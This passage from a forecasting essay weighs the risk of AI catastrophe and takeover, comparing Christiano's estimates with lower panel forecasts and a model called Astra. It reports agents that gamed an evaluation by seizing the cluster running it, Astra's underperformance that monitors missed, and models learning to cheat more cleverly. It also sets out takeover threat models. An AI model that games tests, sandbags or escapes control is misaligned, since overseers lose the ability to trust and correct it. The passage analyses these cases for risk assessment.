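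| Place near the trend | 1.2 | 1.2% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Critical rating and cyber tests | 2.0 | 2.4% | 1.7 | 2.0% |
| AISI's 29.2%, with OpenAI's 0% | 2.1 | 4.8% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| Access limits and safeguards | 0.4 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| Incidents with other agents | 1.7 | 3.3% | 1.2 | 1.6% |
| Record since September | 1.0 | 3.3% | 1.0 | 1.6% |

Treating the items as independent gives 3.3%, about twice the corrected forecast of 1.6%, because the forecaster raises the forecast four times for the same fact. The index, the rating, the AISI simulation and the incidents are all evidence that Astra is good at hacking.

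The error is larger for someone who reads only the alarming items. Without the safeguards, the independent calculation gives 8% and the corrected one gives 3.1%. With the safeguards included and an AISI ratio of 4.6, the independent calculation gives 7%.

The earlier formula for correlated test scores offers a rough check on the corrected ratios. The two methods give the same total for the four items that raise the forecast if the correlation between those items is about 0.3. At the correlation of 0.68 used earlier, the four items would count as only 1.3 independent ones, and the final forecast would be back at about 1%. But the formula treats the items as interchangeable, and the AISI result contains evidence about conduct that capability scores lack. For six items, working out what each adds to the previous ones is better than relying on one average correlation.

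### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, and keeping the others at their central values, gives these forecasts:

| Input | Range | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.3% to 3% | 0.5% to 4.7% |
| Safeguards | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.6% to 2.8% |
| Critical rating and cyber tests | 1.1 to 3.2 | 1.0% to 2.9% |
| AISI's result | 1.0 to 2.1 | 1.2% to 2.5% |
| Place near the trend | 1.0 to 1.7 | 1.3% to 2.2% |
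| Incidents with other agents | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.3% to 2.1% |
| Record since September | 0.8 to 1.3 | 1.3% to 2.0% |

If each range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the prior accounts for about half of the forecast's uncertainty and the safeguards for nearly a quarter. AISI's result accounts for about 6%, although it produced the most alarming headline. A forecaster with another day should therefore use it to study how often investigators attribute large cyber losses to AI models, or how well Astra's safeguards withstand determined attackers.

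Combining all the ranges gives a forecast of roughly 0.3% to 7%. If the median is 1.6%, the mean is about 2.5%. The mean is the better single number to report, as with Righetti's model.

### Christiano's numbers

Much higher numbers were in the news during Astra's third month of use. On 9 November, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He leads the Alignment Research Center, helped to invent the training method behind ChatGPT, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, though he stresses that he speaks only for himself. In the transcript, published by 80,000 Hours as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "call[ing] the shots", when even a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person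 could stop the US military.

He also told the audience that he had no quantitative model or reference class for such an event, so any number would be a subjective opinion. He has still given several estimates, for different events.

| When | Event | Period | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
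| November lectures | Misaligned AI makes normal life impossible | One year | Perhaps 20% |
| November lectures | Takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
| 16 November | Takeover | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

The September figures come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg also reports the 20%, as the personal view of one OpenAI Foundation board member and not a company forecast. The definition includes people who are dead or enslaved, but also people whose lives are disrupted by the collateral damage, so a severe cyberattack that a country took months to repair might count. Headlines that reported a 20% chance of death or slavery left out this disruption, which probably adds the most to the number.

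The 10% comes from Christiano's interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Christiano also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If the takeover risk all comes from superintelligence, 10% implies that he thinks humans would lose control in about 30% of the cases where it arrives. His actual figure must be higher, since he puts the risk at significantly more than 10% if nobody slows down.

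### What raised his estimate

If loss of control and takeover are the same event, going from 4% to 10% in two months requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The Hugging Face attack can't justify that increase, because Christiano's 4% already included it. The attack happened in July, and when he joined the board in September he was already citing recent incidents as public evidence that the danger was more than theoretical, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*.

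The rise came mostly from evidence about speed. Christiano said he updated substantially on AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and on reports from Anthropic and METR consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in pace over the previous six to twelve months. Infobae reports that he raised the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, doubling the odds, while describing the data as low-confidence. He also cited a set of freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI systems acceptably completed fewer than 2% of them a year earlier and about 40% now.

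How much a report should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster already believed. Three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data, which they could not publish, and concluded that it agreed with the public benchmarks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) says one should have expected this result, since it matched the existing trend and what laboratory staff had been saying. The report was therefore much more informative for a forecaster who had suspected that the public benchmarks exaggerated the change than for one who had already assumed a doubling.

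### Why the panels' numbers are so much lower

At its launch in September, AIRO, the panel of AI models described earlier, estimated a 0.01% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within twelve months. Christiano's 10% estimate for a takeover is 1,000 times as high. An invented but plausible breakdown shows how such a gap can arise.

| Source of the gap | Christiano's side | AIRO's side | Factor |
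|---|---|---|---|
| Event: a takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity | Any takeover | Half of takeovers | 2 |
| Chance of superintelligence within a year | 33% | 2% | 17 |
| Weight given to the 2026 incidents | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Other beliefs about whether humans would lose control | | | 13 |

Definitions explain little of this gap. They matter more in comparing the 20% for severe disruption with forecasts of mass death, and they matter a great deal for Astra, because Christiano's numbers cover every AI system, including those nobody has built yet. Someone who accepted all his numbers could still give the Astra question about 2.5%, because most of the risk he describes comes from Astra's successors. A successful takeover might also leave no court able to attribute it to anyone.

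Beliefs about timing contribute far more. Even people who follow the field closely disagree about an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI systems quickly produces systems more competent than any human expert. In Patel's (2026) interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance of one before 2029 at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Neither considers this a huge difference, but their odds differ by at least a factor of four. The LEAP experts' forecasts also date from May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the autumn's mathematical results, which may explain part of their difference from Christiano.

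The third row concerns the dispute over the incidents themselves. The hypothesis is that current training methods, applied to much more capable models, would produce systems that try to seize control. Someone impressed by the Hugging Face attack might give it a 90% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and 30% if it is false. Someone unimpressed might say 90% and 70%, because agents under pressure to score well will exploit a badly isolated test environment whether or not the hypothesis is true. If both start with a prior of 10%, the first person moves to 25% and the second to 12.5%. They still disagree, but the gap is small compared with the other disagreements.

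### How far the incidents should move anyone

The Hugging Face attack did little damage, so the best argument for a large update is the pattern of the attack. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano describes the harms so far as "very small-scale". But in his account the agents went through most of the stages of a takeover attempt. They were pursuing a high score and ended up controlling the cluster that ran their evaluation. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the lectures, the main things missing were treating humans as obstacles to overcome and aiming to take over completely. More capable models could do both even if training rewarded the same things as now. Christiano adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This concern is harder to dismiss because monitors missed Astra's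 underperformance.

He gives very little weight to the absence of past catastrophes for the same reason. Earlier models were too weak to take over anything, so their harmless record is not evidence about how a model capable of takeover would behave.

The best argument for a small update starts from the same missing stages. An agent that wants to fool a scorer may have no further use for power once it has done so. thezvi, who largely shares Christiano's worry, lists several ways such an episode could end well: the AI might stop after getting its reward, reject the whole plan because of the risks, or go wrong visibly while people can still reverse it. He thinks the central disagreement is whether humanity could recover from a similar incident with a far stronger model, and doubts that most people accept Christiano's answer. The attack also happened inside a faulty test environment, and OpenAI's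 next flagship never left its authorised target in the test built afterwards. If that result holds outside OpenAI's own test, developers can correct this kind of behaviour, but AISI's 29.2% figure is a strong reason to doubt that it does.

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological threats but sees no credible near-term route to extinction, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Someone with that view could answer the Astra question with a probability of 2.5% or more while giving a takeover a probability close to zero.

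On present evidence, the incidents justify a moderate update about conduct, perhaps a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 3 for the hypothesis that similar training would produce power-seeking in much stronger systems. That is not enough to raise a forecast from 0.01% to 10%. The main reason to accept Christiano's estimate should be the evidence that AI research is accelerating, and a reader who rejects the estimate should be able to say what is wrong with that evidence.

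If 2027 passes without an AI takeover, that will be only weak evidence for AIRO's estimate over Christiano's, because the outcome is 99.99% probable on AIRO's estimate and 90% probable on Christiano's, a ratio of only 1.1. Predictions about capability can separate the two sides sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, with full automation of work most likely around 2040. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that result will have been about 1.5 times as probable for someone who gave superintelligence a 2% chance as for someone who gave it a one-in-three chance.
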